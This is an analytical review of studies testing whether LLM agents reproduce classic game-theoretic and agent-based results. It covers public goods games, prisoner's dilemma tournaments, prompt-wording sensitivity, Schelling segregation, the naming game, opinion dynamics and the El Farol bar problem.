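A repeated game lets players revise their beliefs. Teo ran the ten-round public goods game, without punishment, in 360 settings that combined six model sizes, five temperatures, two levels of compression, tuned and untuned versions, and neutral, cooperative and competitive descriptions. The human benchmark was 96 people in St. Gallen who had played by the same rules.

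The human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, or about 8 of their 20 tokens over the game. The average for each model size rose by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens a round. Only a few settings showed any decline. All of them used the 3-billion model with the competitive description, and the steepest decline was 0.63 tokens a round. Neither group matches a selfish rational agent, but the people moved towards free-riding and the models mostly did not. (Adding a punishment stage didn't help the models either.)

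Teo's explanation is that a model recognises the type of game, retrieves a suitable level of cooperation from its training and sticks to it. But the models could respond to other players when the prompt asked directly. Teo told them what the other three would contribute, from 0 to 20 tokens, and recorded the reply. For each extra token from the others, the 32-billion-parameter model gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more, depending on the temperature, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 0.12 to 0.23 more. People who cooperate conditionally give 0.5 to 0.7 more. A payoff maximiser would not respond at all, so on this measure the larger model was more like people, and less like a rational agent, than the smaller one.

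The contributions could also have stayed flat because each group consisted of copies of the same model. Suppose every agent gives 5 tokens plus half of what the others gave on average in the previous round. If all four start at 10, they will give 10 in every round, even though each is responding to the others. If a free-rider who gives nothing replaces one of them, the other three drop to 8.3 in the next round, then to 7.8, and continue towards 7.5. Human groups often include free-riders, while a group of identical models may have none. To test whether the models fail to learn, a researcher could put one rule-based free-rider in each group and see whether the others cut their contributions.

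Theory also gives some reason to expect models to learn. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that agents will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if they both forecast their opponents' moves from past play and respond well to the forecast. Teo's Qwen models show no sign of moving toward equilibrium over ten rounds, though ten rounds may be too few to test a result about long-run play.

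Teo's study is a working draft by a single researcher and covers one older model family. It is good evidence that changing the settings of Qwen 2.5 does not reproduce the human decline, but weak evidence about LLM agents in general.

### Reasoning back from the last round

The Qwen models did not cut their contributions in the round marked as final. Newer models differ sharply on this point. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including ten-round social dilemmas whose prompts stated the number of rounds.

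| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 2.7% | below 2.7% |

People typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round of such games. Of Affonso's models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro defected at the end, but the Claude Opus models still cooperated more often than not, so Teo's summary that the models defect at the end is true of some but not all of them.

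GPT-5 Nano appears to be the most rational of the three, since backward reasoning recommends defecting from the first round. But that recommendation assumes an opponent who reasons in the same way, and Affonso's models also played against fixed strategies. One of these was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The payoffs were the same as in Madmoun and Lahlou's prisoner's dilemma, so ten rounds against tit-for-tat earn:

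- 14 points for always defecting
- 30 points for always cooperating
- 32 points for cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round.

Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is the best response to this opponent, and GPT-5 Nano's earns less than half as much. We therefore learn little about how rational a model is from its cooperation rate unless we also know its opponent.

The Claude models gave up a small gain in the last round. Affonso notes references to fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning even then, so the models may value cooperation for its own sake. Or they may not apply backward reasoning to cooperation. The results are consistent with both explanations.

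### Do stronger models come closer to the rational benchmark?

In games with a clear mathematical answer, language models generally play much as a rational agent would. Dong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, chose an action consistent with a Nash equilibrium in 99.5% of two-player games shown as payoff tables. The other models did so in 64 to 85% of games when they answered immediately and 73 to 94% when the prompt asked them to reason first. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) reports that reasoning also brings models' estimates of a game's payoff closer to the theoretical optimum. Teo cites an experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which frontier models playing the beauty contest guessed around 18, about half the human average.

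Affonso also found that the 25 models resembled one another in competition and coordination. Scores for strategic depth, for example, ranged only from 0.54 to 0.90. An older result about an auction or a guessing game might therefore carry over from one company's model to another's.

Cooperation rates varied far more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Part of the gap between models may come from the test itself, because the strongest models played only fixed strategies, with one trial per condition, while the smaller models also played one another. But the difference in opponents can't explain most of the gap, because after the other player cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%.

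The trend across generations also depended on the company:

- Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano.
- In Google's Flash series it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3.
- Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%.

The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the fall in cooperation among OpenAI's models may be partly due to their small size rather than their newness. Affonso found that the company behind a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. Teo cites two 2025 studies in which reasoning models free-rode more in public goods games, but the larger Claude models seem to show the opposite trend. All of these models predate the best ones of late 2026, and the trends are too mixed for me to extrapolate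 any of them.

Teo's earlier paper, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), treats a human decision as a rational baseline plus a correction, and argues that models are reliable stand-ins for people only where the correction is small. Results from calculation games fit this idea fairly well, since better models move toward the baseline and away from how people play. Social dilemmas fit it less well, because Claude Opus 4.6 is further from the selfish baseline than people are, so it seems to have a correction of its own.

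### Sensitivity to wording

Sensitivity to wording is easiest to test against a reference model, an older simulation whose correct output the researcher can compute at every step. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) uses the Hegselmann–Krause model of opinion change, in which each agent's opinion is a number between −1 and 1. At every step, the agent adopts the average opinion of the neighbours whose opinions are close enough to its own.

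In the LLM version, the model wrote each agent's opinion as a social media post about free markets and planned economies. It then read the neighbours' posts and wrote an updated opinion, and a final prompt turned that text back into a number. With carefully chosen prompts, Llama 2 followed the reference model reasonably well. In one setting with 20 agents, it ended up on the wrong side of the debate in 11.8% of updates.

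Ju and colleagues then changed the final prompt from asking whether the author supported a given system, yes or no, to asking which of the two systems the author supported. Errors rose from 11.8% to 44.0% in one setting, the largest increase of the four reported, but only from 15.5% to 18.4% in another. The new wording affected only the step that converts text into numbers, and the agents' instructions for forming opinions stayed the same. The experiment therefore shows that the measurement was sensitive to the prompt's wording, not that the agents changed their opinions.

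The study is also known for finding that simulations are sensitive to whitespace, but its evidence for this is weaker. Removing line breaks and apostrophes from the prompts improved Llama 3's average distance from the reference model from 2.1 to 1.2 in one setting, while the share of wrong-side errors in that setting stayed at 5.5%. Results in most other settings barely changed.

Later models can still play very differently after a small change to the prompt. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.2 play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Every prompt told the agent to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit and stay competitive. The copies cooperated 98.2% of the time when these instructions were written as two sentences, but 23.0% of the time when they were written as a bulleted list. The two versions are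 not identical, since the list gives "Stay strategic and competitive" its own line, but few researchers would expect such a difference to matter.

The table shows the largest change in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of rewording produced in self-play.

| Model | Format of the agent's description | Wording of the game | Format of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
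| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

Some changes therefore affected the models' play and others barely did, and nobody could have predicted which from the prompts alone. Switching from sentences to bullets moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against fixed opponents such as tit-for-tat, compared with 75 in self-play, probably because one copy's defection leads the other to defect. The effect was also larger in self-play for Claude and Gemini, but smaller for DeepSeek.

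In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran social dilemmas in English and Vietnamese with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Changing the language sometimes affected play as much as changing the model did.

Claims about sensitivity to wording also need checking. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared three descriptions of the same bluffing game, using GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku. Its first version reported that rewording the game eliminated bluffing, but the authors later traced this result to an error in their analysis. In the corrected data, wording still had the largest of the robustness effects they measured, but ten games per condition were too few to say much about its size.

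### Why copies of one model vary less than people

A simulation of 100 people usually runs the same model 100 times. The copies share the same parameters and often nearly the same prompt, so they lack the differences found among human players. In Teo's beauty contest, human guesses spread over several levels of reasoning, with one cluster between 22 and 33 and another around 50 and above. Nearly all of each Qwen model's guesses fell at one or two points.

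Training may also pull models towards the typical answer. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) discusses an experiment by Mei and colleagues in which a randomly chosen LLM answer was, on average, more probable under the human distribution than a randomly chosen human's answer. A model can score well on this measure by always giving the most common response, but a simulated population of such agents would lack the unusual behavior found among people.

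The obvious remedy is to raise the sampling temperature. A language model gives each possible next word a score z, and at temperature T the chance of choosing that word is proportional to

exp(z / T).

Suppose a model is choosing between a guess of 33, with a score of 5, and a guess of 22, with a score of 2. It chooses 33 about 95% of the time at a temperature of 1, and about 82% of the time at a temperature of 2. Every copy of the model still chooses 33 more often than 22, so raising the temperature doesn't create a group of players who consistently think one step further.

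The difference matters most over several rounds. In a public goods game with 100 people, 50 might always give 20 tokens and 50 always give nothing. If 100 copies of a model played instead, each might choose between 20 and nothing at random every round, with equal probability. The two groups would look alike in any single round. Over ten rounds, however, each person would average either 20 or 0, while most of the copies would average near 10. A rule that excluded persistent free-riders would therefore remove half of the people but almost none of the copies.

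Experiments with temperature mostly support this argument. In a language-judgement task, *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) found that a model's answers stayed highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed nine papers that had measured variation. Only two found as much variation as among people, and neither temperature nor detailed personas reliably raised variation to human levels. However, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that a higher temperature brought the spread of answers closer to the human spread in a replication of an operations management experiment. Even if the spreads match, that doesn't show that the simulated population contains the right kinds of people.

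Mixing different agents reproduces human variation better than adding noise to identical ones. When Teo pooled agents from several settings, a measure of relative spread rose from 0.109 for a single setting to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200. A researcher can also mix models from different companies, which would at least combine reciprocators like Claude Opus 4.6 with defectors like GPT-5 Nano. But the researcher then has to choose how many of each to include, just as the designer of a rule-based model chooses how many agents free-ride.

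## Do classic collective patterns survive when rules are replaced by language models?

Small differences in how each LLM agent responds can add up over many encounters, so agents that look reasonable individually can still produce unfamiliar collective behavior. Zhang and colleagues replaced the rules in ten classic agent-based models with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all much less capable than the models of late 2026. They scored each run by how closely it matched the average of ten rule-based runs, with 1 for a perfect match. Individual rule-based runs averaged 0.911 rather than 1 because chance makes each run a little different. The three LLMs averaged between 0.885 and 0.900.

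Some of these scores measure very little, even though together they suggest that the old results transfer almost perfectly. For Schelling's segregation model, the score compares only the number of satisfied residents at the start and at the end, and the starting number describes a random layout before anyone has moved. In another of the ten models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than the rules did, because their runs stayed closer to the rules' average than individual rule-based runs did.

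### Segregation

In Schelling's model, residents from two groups live on a grid with some empty squares, and each resident follows one rule:

IF (neighbours from own group ÷ all neighbours) < T, THEN move.

In Schelling's model with a threshold of 3/8, a resident with eight neighbours stays as long as at least three of them belong to the resident's own group, so everyone is content to be in a local minority. Schelling found that the population still sorts itself into segregated areas. When a resident leaves, nearby members of the same group have one fewer similar neighbour, which can push them below the threshold too.

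A common measure of the result is the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ Σ |aᵢ/A − bᵢ/B|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of members of each group in district i, and A and B are the groups' total sizes. If one of two districts holds 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and the other district holds the rest, D is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. An even mix gives 0 and complete separation gives 1.

In *Eco3S*, Wei, Cheng and colleagues (2026) present a platform that builds LLM simulations from a plain-language request. In its Schelling demonstration, D rose from 0.29 to 0.74. However, the design specified that agents relocate when the similarity of their neighbours falls below a threshold, so Schelling's rule was part of the simulation before any LLM made a decision. The team also tested the platform on another scenario, with models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek.

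One of the platform's LLM agents also compares the results with the trends predicted in the design document. If they don't match, another agent changes the settings or prompts, for up to ten attempts. The platform would therefore have treated a run without segregation as a fault and tried to fix it. The demonstration shows that the platform can build a working Schelling model, but it is hardly evidence that LLM agents segregate.

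Zhang and colleagues varied how much information the agents received. When the LLM received the same neighbourhood numbers as the rule, every agent was satisfied by step 12, much as under the rule. When the prompt described the neighbourhood in words and gave the agents moving costs and patience, the population reached the same segregated state more slowly, at step 18.

The same team then applied the model to Chicago, with 19,235 weighted agents in the city's 781 census tracts. They started from the 2010 Census, displaced 15% of households at random, and used DeepSeek-V3 to decide who moved and where. The displacement lowered the Black–White index from 0.835 to 0.716. The table shows the index 15 steps later.

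| Who decides | Black–White index |
|---|---|
| Rule with a separate threshold for each group | 0.875 |
| Rule that weighs race, cost, schools, safety and other factors | 0.839 |
| *2010 Census* | *0.835* |
| Schelling's rule, moving to the most similar neighbouring tract | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.782 |
| Schelling's rule, moving to a random neighbouring tract | 0.743 |
| Random moves | about 0.05 |

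Three of the rules came closer to the real figure than the LLM did. The LLM did better on Asian–White segregation, ending at 0.435 against a census value of 0.434, while the two rules at the top of the table overshot. Moves by LLM households also fell from about 1,050 in the first step to 250 in the last, whereas the rule-based households kept moving as often as the simulation allowed.

Much of this restraint came from the harness, which capped the number of moves and barred households from tracts with too high a share of their own race. When the team removed the limits on moving, the LLM population overshot the census too. The own-race ceiling isn't listed among the limits that also applied to the rule-based agents, so the comparison may favour the LLM.

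The team also supplied the households' preferences, giving each household type an ideal share of its own group taken from published studies. One White household explained its decision by saying that White residents were "below preferred threshold". When the team removed race from the prompt, the index fell by 0.033 instead of rising by 0.110. The experiment shows that DeepSeek-V3 can act on a stated preference, but not whether LLM agents would segregate without one. The hybrid model with a single LLM agent doesn't show this either, since it also kept Schelling's threshold in code.

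### Naming conventions

The naming game models how a group settles on a shared word without anyone in charge. In the usual version, two agents meet at random and one says a name from its list. If the listener knows the name, both delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds it to its list. Many names circulate for a while, then the whole population quickly settles on one, and every name has the same chance of being the one it settles on.

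Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a version with groups of 24 LLM agents and ten letters as names. Agents were paired, and each chose a letter, gaining 100 points if the two letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five encounters and didn't mention a wider population. The models were Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024.

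Every population converged on one letter, and all except those running on Llama 2 did so within about 15 rounds. The simple naming game predicts a similar convergence curve. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. But some letters won more often than others, even with models that chose evenly among them in the first round.

A game with only two names, Q and M, shows where this bias comes from. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. After one encounter, they almost always kept a name that had matched and switched if it hadn't. The bias appeared after two failures. Agents who had played M and then Q, without a match either time, chose M next in 84.8% of cases, while agents who had failed with Q and then M chose Q in only 45.1%. A rule that treats names as interchangeable would give the same figure for both. Differences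 like this build up as agents meet, so testing a single agent with no history would not reveal which name the group will choose.

The team then tested how many committed agents, which always use an alternative name, it takes to overturn an established one. The tipping point is between 10% and 40% of the population in theoretical models and was 25% in an experiment with people. In the LLM populations, it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group was using. The lowest figure was a single agent in a Llama 3 population of 48. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker name without any committed agents.

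Most of these populations therefore have a tipping point, as in the older models, but the old estimates of where it lies are of little use. Someone who relied on the human figure of 25% to protect a group of LLM agents from manipulation could be using a threshold that is far too high or far too low.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may simply have recognised a well-known experiment. They showed the game's prompt to an LLM, which identified it as a coordination game, recommended repeating a successful choice and predicted rapid convergence. They also argued that consensus is trivial if agents keep using whichever name last produced a match.

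Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the LLM had described a game between two players. When they asked several models directly, every answer described one opponent rather than a population. Repeating the first successful choice works well with one partner, but in a population it would leave different pairs stuck on different names.

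The agents nearly always switched names after a failure, but switching alone wouldn't solve this problem. If an agent using Q meets one using M and both switch, they swap names, and the population contains as many Qs as before. To reach agreement, the agents had to respond to more of their history than the latest encounter. The advice that Barrie and Törnberg obtained from an LLM is therefore not enough to explain the result.

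The reply also cites the biases and the committed minorities, which are even harder to attribute to recall. Remembering only that such games converge would give a model no reason to prefer M, or to give up a name that everyone already used. Recall could still have influenced how the agents responded to longer histories, and the authors accept that this is difficult to rule out. They report that in informal tests in early 2024, most LLMs said they had based their choices in the ultimatum game on the published literature. This is less of a problem for the naming game because nothing in the literature indicates which letter should win.

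### Opinions

Under the majority-vote rule, an agent adopts whichever of two opinions most of its neighbours hold. In a bounded-confidence model, such as the Hegselmann–Krause model described earlier, an agent with an opinion of 0.50 and a bound of 0.15 considers only neighbours with opinions between 0.35 and 0.65. A wide bound usually brings the population to agreement, while a narrow one leaves several camps that no longer influence one another.

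Language models respond to majorities too, but they don't all switch at one half. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) told agents what percentage of their peers had given the opposite answer to questions about topics such as green energy. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% disagreed, whereas GPT-4o-mini could switch when only a minority disagreed. If six of an agent's ten neighbours disagreed with it, an agent following the majority rule would switch, as would GPT-4o-mini, but Gemini would not. The direction of the switch, from yes to no or from no to yes, also mattered, whereas the majority rule is the same in both directions.

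Other experiments produced results that a majority rule would not predict. In *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024), 18 agents discussed in pairs how much funding an item should receive. In one set of runs, 16 began in favour of full funding, one wanted partial funding and one wanted none. If agents copied the majority, nearly all would end up supporting full funding. The table shows the final opinions of Llama 3 agents with 70 billion parameters.

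| Item | Full funding | Partial funding | No funding or no amount given |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thing A" | 6.7% | 93.3% | 0% |
| Affordable housing | 14.4% | 84.7% | 0.8% |
| Destructive bombs | 2.2% | 15.0% | 82.8% |

The agents looked for a midpoint between their own position and their partner's, and once they had compromised they rarely went back. Support for partial funding therefore replaced an initial majority of 16 to 2. When the topic was the bombs, the agents mostly raised ethical objections instead of compromising. But when opinions about the bombs were evenly divided at the start, 66% of the agents ended up supporting partial funding, so compromising can also preserve a position that the model's agents would otherwise oppose.

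Mistral 7B agents instead mostly ended up giving "Thing A" no funding or refusing to name an amount. The answer format also affected how much agents agreed. They usually reached consensus when they had to choose between full, partial and no funding, but more disagreement remained when they wrote freely.

The network can also preserve disagreement. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 agents debate whether a ship with all its parts replaced is still the same ship. They varied how strongly agents were linked to others who started with the same opinion. When half the population started out strongly agreeing and half strongly disagreeing, agents running on Llama 3.2 3B moved towards agreement in mixed networks, usually within 20 rounds. In a fully separated network, the change was slower and several opinions remained.

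Gemma 3 4B agents barely changed their opinions in any network, so the population stayed split in half. On a chart, this would look like a bounded-confidence model with a narrow bound, in which agents ignore opinions too far from their own. But the Gemma agents began to shift in mixed networks once the prompt told each one what its neighbours thought, which suggests that the distance between opinions hadn't been stopping them.

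The same information made Llama's drift stronger. Even when only 10 of the 100 agents agreed with the statement at the start, most ended up agreeing in every network except the fully separated one. One of those networks was mostly segregated by opinion, so the typical dissenter was surrounded by other dissenters and a majority rule would have preserved their view. It is less clear whether Llama is biased towards this particular answer about the ship or just towards agreeing. An earlier study by the same team reversed the statement and found that the effect depended heavily on the model.

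Both models are very small, but the results from all three studies make it risky to apply a single update rule from the older literature to LLM populations. A forecaster would need to know which way the particular model leans as well as how the agents are connected.

### A crowded bar

The El Farol problem, which the economist Brian Arthur published in 1994, concerns a bar that people enjoy only if it is less than 60% full. Everyone decides independently whether to go, knowing only past attendance. No single forecast can work for everyone, because if they all expect an empty bar, they all go and it is packed. Arthur's simulated agents had various forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the past month", and relied on those that had worked. Attendance fluctuated around 60%, even though no agent was trying to keep it there.

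Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle. The agents could move and talk to others nearby, and those inside the bar learned whether it was comfortable, meaning that it held fewer than 12 people. Although the prompt gave them no task, most went to the bar, and in all ten runs attendance tended to settle slightly above the threshold.

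The agents responded to crowding. Those inside chose to stay put 76.5% of the time when the bar was comfortable and 42.4% when it wasn't. But they also had motives that Arthur's agents lacked. They waited outside for friends, invited one another in and praised the atmosphere despite the crowd, and those who had been inside longest were the least likely to leave. When the bar was replaced with a library, agents no longer gathered in groups before going in. Attendance near capacity therefore resembles Arthur's result but has a different cause, and it might not occur in a different venue.

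In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), Mori and Johnson compared LLM agents that did not converse with agents that chose at random. Groups of three or four agents repeatedly chose whether to use a resource with a fixed capacity. With four agents and room for two, agents who each tossed a coin would overload the resource in 31.25% of rounds (5 of 16 possible outcomes). The smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and the larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5%.

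Coin-tossing is a good standard for the safety of a power grid, but selfish players would not do it. An agent wins a point by going when at most two agents go, or by staying away when more than two go, and otherwise loses a point. Against three coin-tossers, going wins half the time and staying away wins one time in eight, so the best response is always to go. If all four agents went with the same probability and none could gain by changing it, each would go about 65% of the time, and they would overload the resource in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to that overload rate, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

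Model size may not be the reason. The runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities assigned in the prompts, which strongly affected the results. When three agents running on the larger models shared a resource with room for one, groups of cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds and groups of optimists in 89%. The agents' choices within these single-personality groups were almost uncorrelated, so the optimists seem simply to have chosen the resource too often. This doesn't fit Mori and Johnson's suggestion that capable models make the same choices because they reason alike.

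Arthur's result relies on a large population with many different forecasts, so three or four agents are unlikely to reproduce it exactly. Still, the overloads suggest that a designer can't count on LLM agents to spread themselves out as Arthur's agents did. Where overload is dangerous, it would be safer to add randomness in code.

### How far each result transfers

| Model | Direction | Threshold | Size | Process |
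|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segregation | Yes, if the prompt or code supplies the preference | Not tested independently | Mixed in Chicago | Mostly supplied by the modeller |
| Naming game | Yes, groups reach a shared name | Tipping points exist, but in very different places | Similar speed for most models | Differs, because agents favour some names |
| Opinions | Depends on the model | Differs between models | No consistent match | Often compromise or a drift towards agreement |
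| El Farol | Partly, since agents avoid crowds | Near capacity with GPT-4o, often exceeded in small groups | Too much overload in small groups | Differs, with social motives or assigned personalities |

Even the agreement on direction may arise partly because Schelling's result is so well known that a simulation can reproduce it without the agents arriving at it independently. A modeller can write the threshold into the prompt, or an automated system can revise the experiment until segregation appears. An LLM agent might also recognise the grid and the two groups from its training data and move to match the known result. Segregation would rise in the same way in all three cases.

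Results that differ from the textbook pattern are therefore often more informative than results that match it. A model could not have learned from Arthur's work that people wait outside for their friends, or from the naming game that agents should settle on the name M over Q. Renaming things can help separate a model's knowledge of the classic problem from its knowledge of everyday life. When Takata and colleagues shortened "El Farol Bar" to "Bar", their agents behaved much as before, but replacing the bar with a library changed how they arrived. GPT-4o's knowledge of bars seems to have mattered more than any knowledge of the El Farol problem.

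## Do findings about cooperation in repeated games carry over?

Language models have probably read a lot about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so a model playing tit-for-tat is only weak evidence that the older findings carry over. But the older research also makes predictions that are harder to reproduce from memory: how cooperation changes when players are less likely to meet again, how a few accidental defections affect it, and which strategies spread when agents copy the successful ones.

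### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, with the same payoffs as before (3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). Tit-for-tat, the copying strategy described earlier, won against 13 other entries. It also won a second tournament with 63 entries, in which Axelrod concealed the length of the matches so that nobody could plan to defect at the end. Axelrod argued that it won because it never defects first, retaliates at once, forgives as soon as the other player cooperates, isn't designed to outscore its opponent and is easy to understand.

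In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving 1980s code running and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repeats. A more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in the original, won 31%, so tit-for-tat was the most likely winner but far from certain to win.

The other entries also suited tit-for-tat. Entrants knew the result of the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled tit-for-tat or cooperated well with it. When Knight and colleagues added 209 other strategies, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's program, in 16th place. Computer-trained strategies took most of the top places, and they cooperated with each other and exploited weaker opponents.

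Noise hurts tit-for-tat badly. When the team reversed 1% of moves at random, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after that, and they keep taking turns defecting, each averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second accident can leave them both defecting. Over a very long noisy match, they spend equal time in all four combinations of moves and average 2.25 points a round. Strategies that let an occasional defection pass avoid much of this loss.

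The chance of meeting again determines how many points a defector can lose to retaliation. Let p be the chance that the match ends after each round, and suppose the opponent cooperates until the player first defects, then defects in every later round. A player who always cooperates earns 3/p points on average. A player who always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 4 + 1/p.

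| Chance of ending | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

Cooperating scores higher than defecting as long as the chance that the game ends after each round is below 50%. This makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because defecting is the best response to someone who always defects. In Axelrod's second tournament the chance was about 0.35%, so its results concern very long games.

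People cooperate more when the game is likely to continue. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that Q-learning programs respond to the same incentives as people, although they arrive at different strategies. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hardly responded to the chance of continuation. On this point, the older simulated agents predicted human behaviour better than the early LLM agents.

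### Language models enter the tournament

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered LLM agents in seven tournaments, six of which also included ten classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. After each of five phases, the best-scoring strategies gained copies and the worst-scoring lost them. Each prompt listed the payoffs, the chance of the match ending and the moves so far, with instructions to maximise total score and to give both reasoning and a move. The models made almost 32,000 decisions.

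The table shows how often each model cooperated.

| Model | 10% chance of ending | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.1% | 47.3% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 76.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.9% | 80.2% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.6% | 87.1% | 95.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.8% | – | – |

Google's models cooperated less when the expected future was shorter, as theory predicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating between 25% and 75%. The calculated threshold of 50% lies in that range, but with only three settings, we can't tell whether the model switches there or at, say, 35%. OpenAI's models barely changed their behavior between 10% and 25%, and GPT-4o mini cooperated more at 75%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played only in the last tournament, at 10%, so its response to a shorter future is unknown. It was the most forgiving of the three models in that tournament.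 After an opponent had exploited it, it cooperated again 62.6% of the time, compared with 47.3% for GPT-4o mini and 9.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate may have risen to 95.7% because shorter matches contain less retaliation. When matches have a 75% chance of ending after each round, three-quarters of all moves are opening moves, made before an opponent has given the model a reason to retaliate. This doesn't explain why the model kept opening with cooperation even though most matches would last only one round. In one reply, it mentioned the 75% chance of ending and then chose to cooperate in order to build trust.

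How harmful that habit was depended on who else was playing. At 10%, GPT-4o mini grew from two copies to three in a population of 24. At 75%, it was extinct by the third phase, while Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from two copies to 16. The other eight survivors played a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection. The population therefore matched the evolutionary prediction that defectors take over when the future is short, even though one of the two models in it did not follow the incentive to defect.

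Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once. They describe the differences between companies' models as lasting "strategic fingerprints", but Affonso's later tests make that hard to believe. Cooperation fell across OpenAI's small models and rose across Google's, so knowing which company made a model is of little help in predicting how its next one will behave in a short repeated game.

More recent models at least distinguish a single encounter from a repeated one. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including versions of Gemini 3, on four social dilemmas. All six consistently defected when the game was played once. They cooperated somewhat when it was repeated, mostly citing self-interest, which is also why players cooperate in theory. But this cooperation deteriorated drastically when the co-players varied. In theory, strangers can also sustain cooperation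 if they can see each other's records and expect to play again. Agreements that attached payments to particular actions worked better with these models, as did letting players delegate their decisions to a mediator.

### Strategies written once and run as code

Language models that choose each move during play can miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. Partly for this reason, Willis, Du and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies in English before play began (*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, 2025). GPT-4o then turned each strategy into a Python function, and the functions played matches of 1,000 rounds.

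A strategy written in this way is a rule-based agent, even though a language model wrote it. It reacts to its opponent, as tit-for-tat does, but only as its code specifies. It receives no prompt during the match, so it can't be affected by formatting changes like the one in the experiment by Ye and colleagues, where turning two sentences into a bulleted list greatly changed how much GPT-5.2 cooperated. A researcher can also test it exhaustively. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, ran each of their strategies on all 5,461 histories that its opponents could produce in a short four-player game. The same test on a model that decides afresh each round would cover only one wording of each history.

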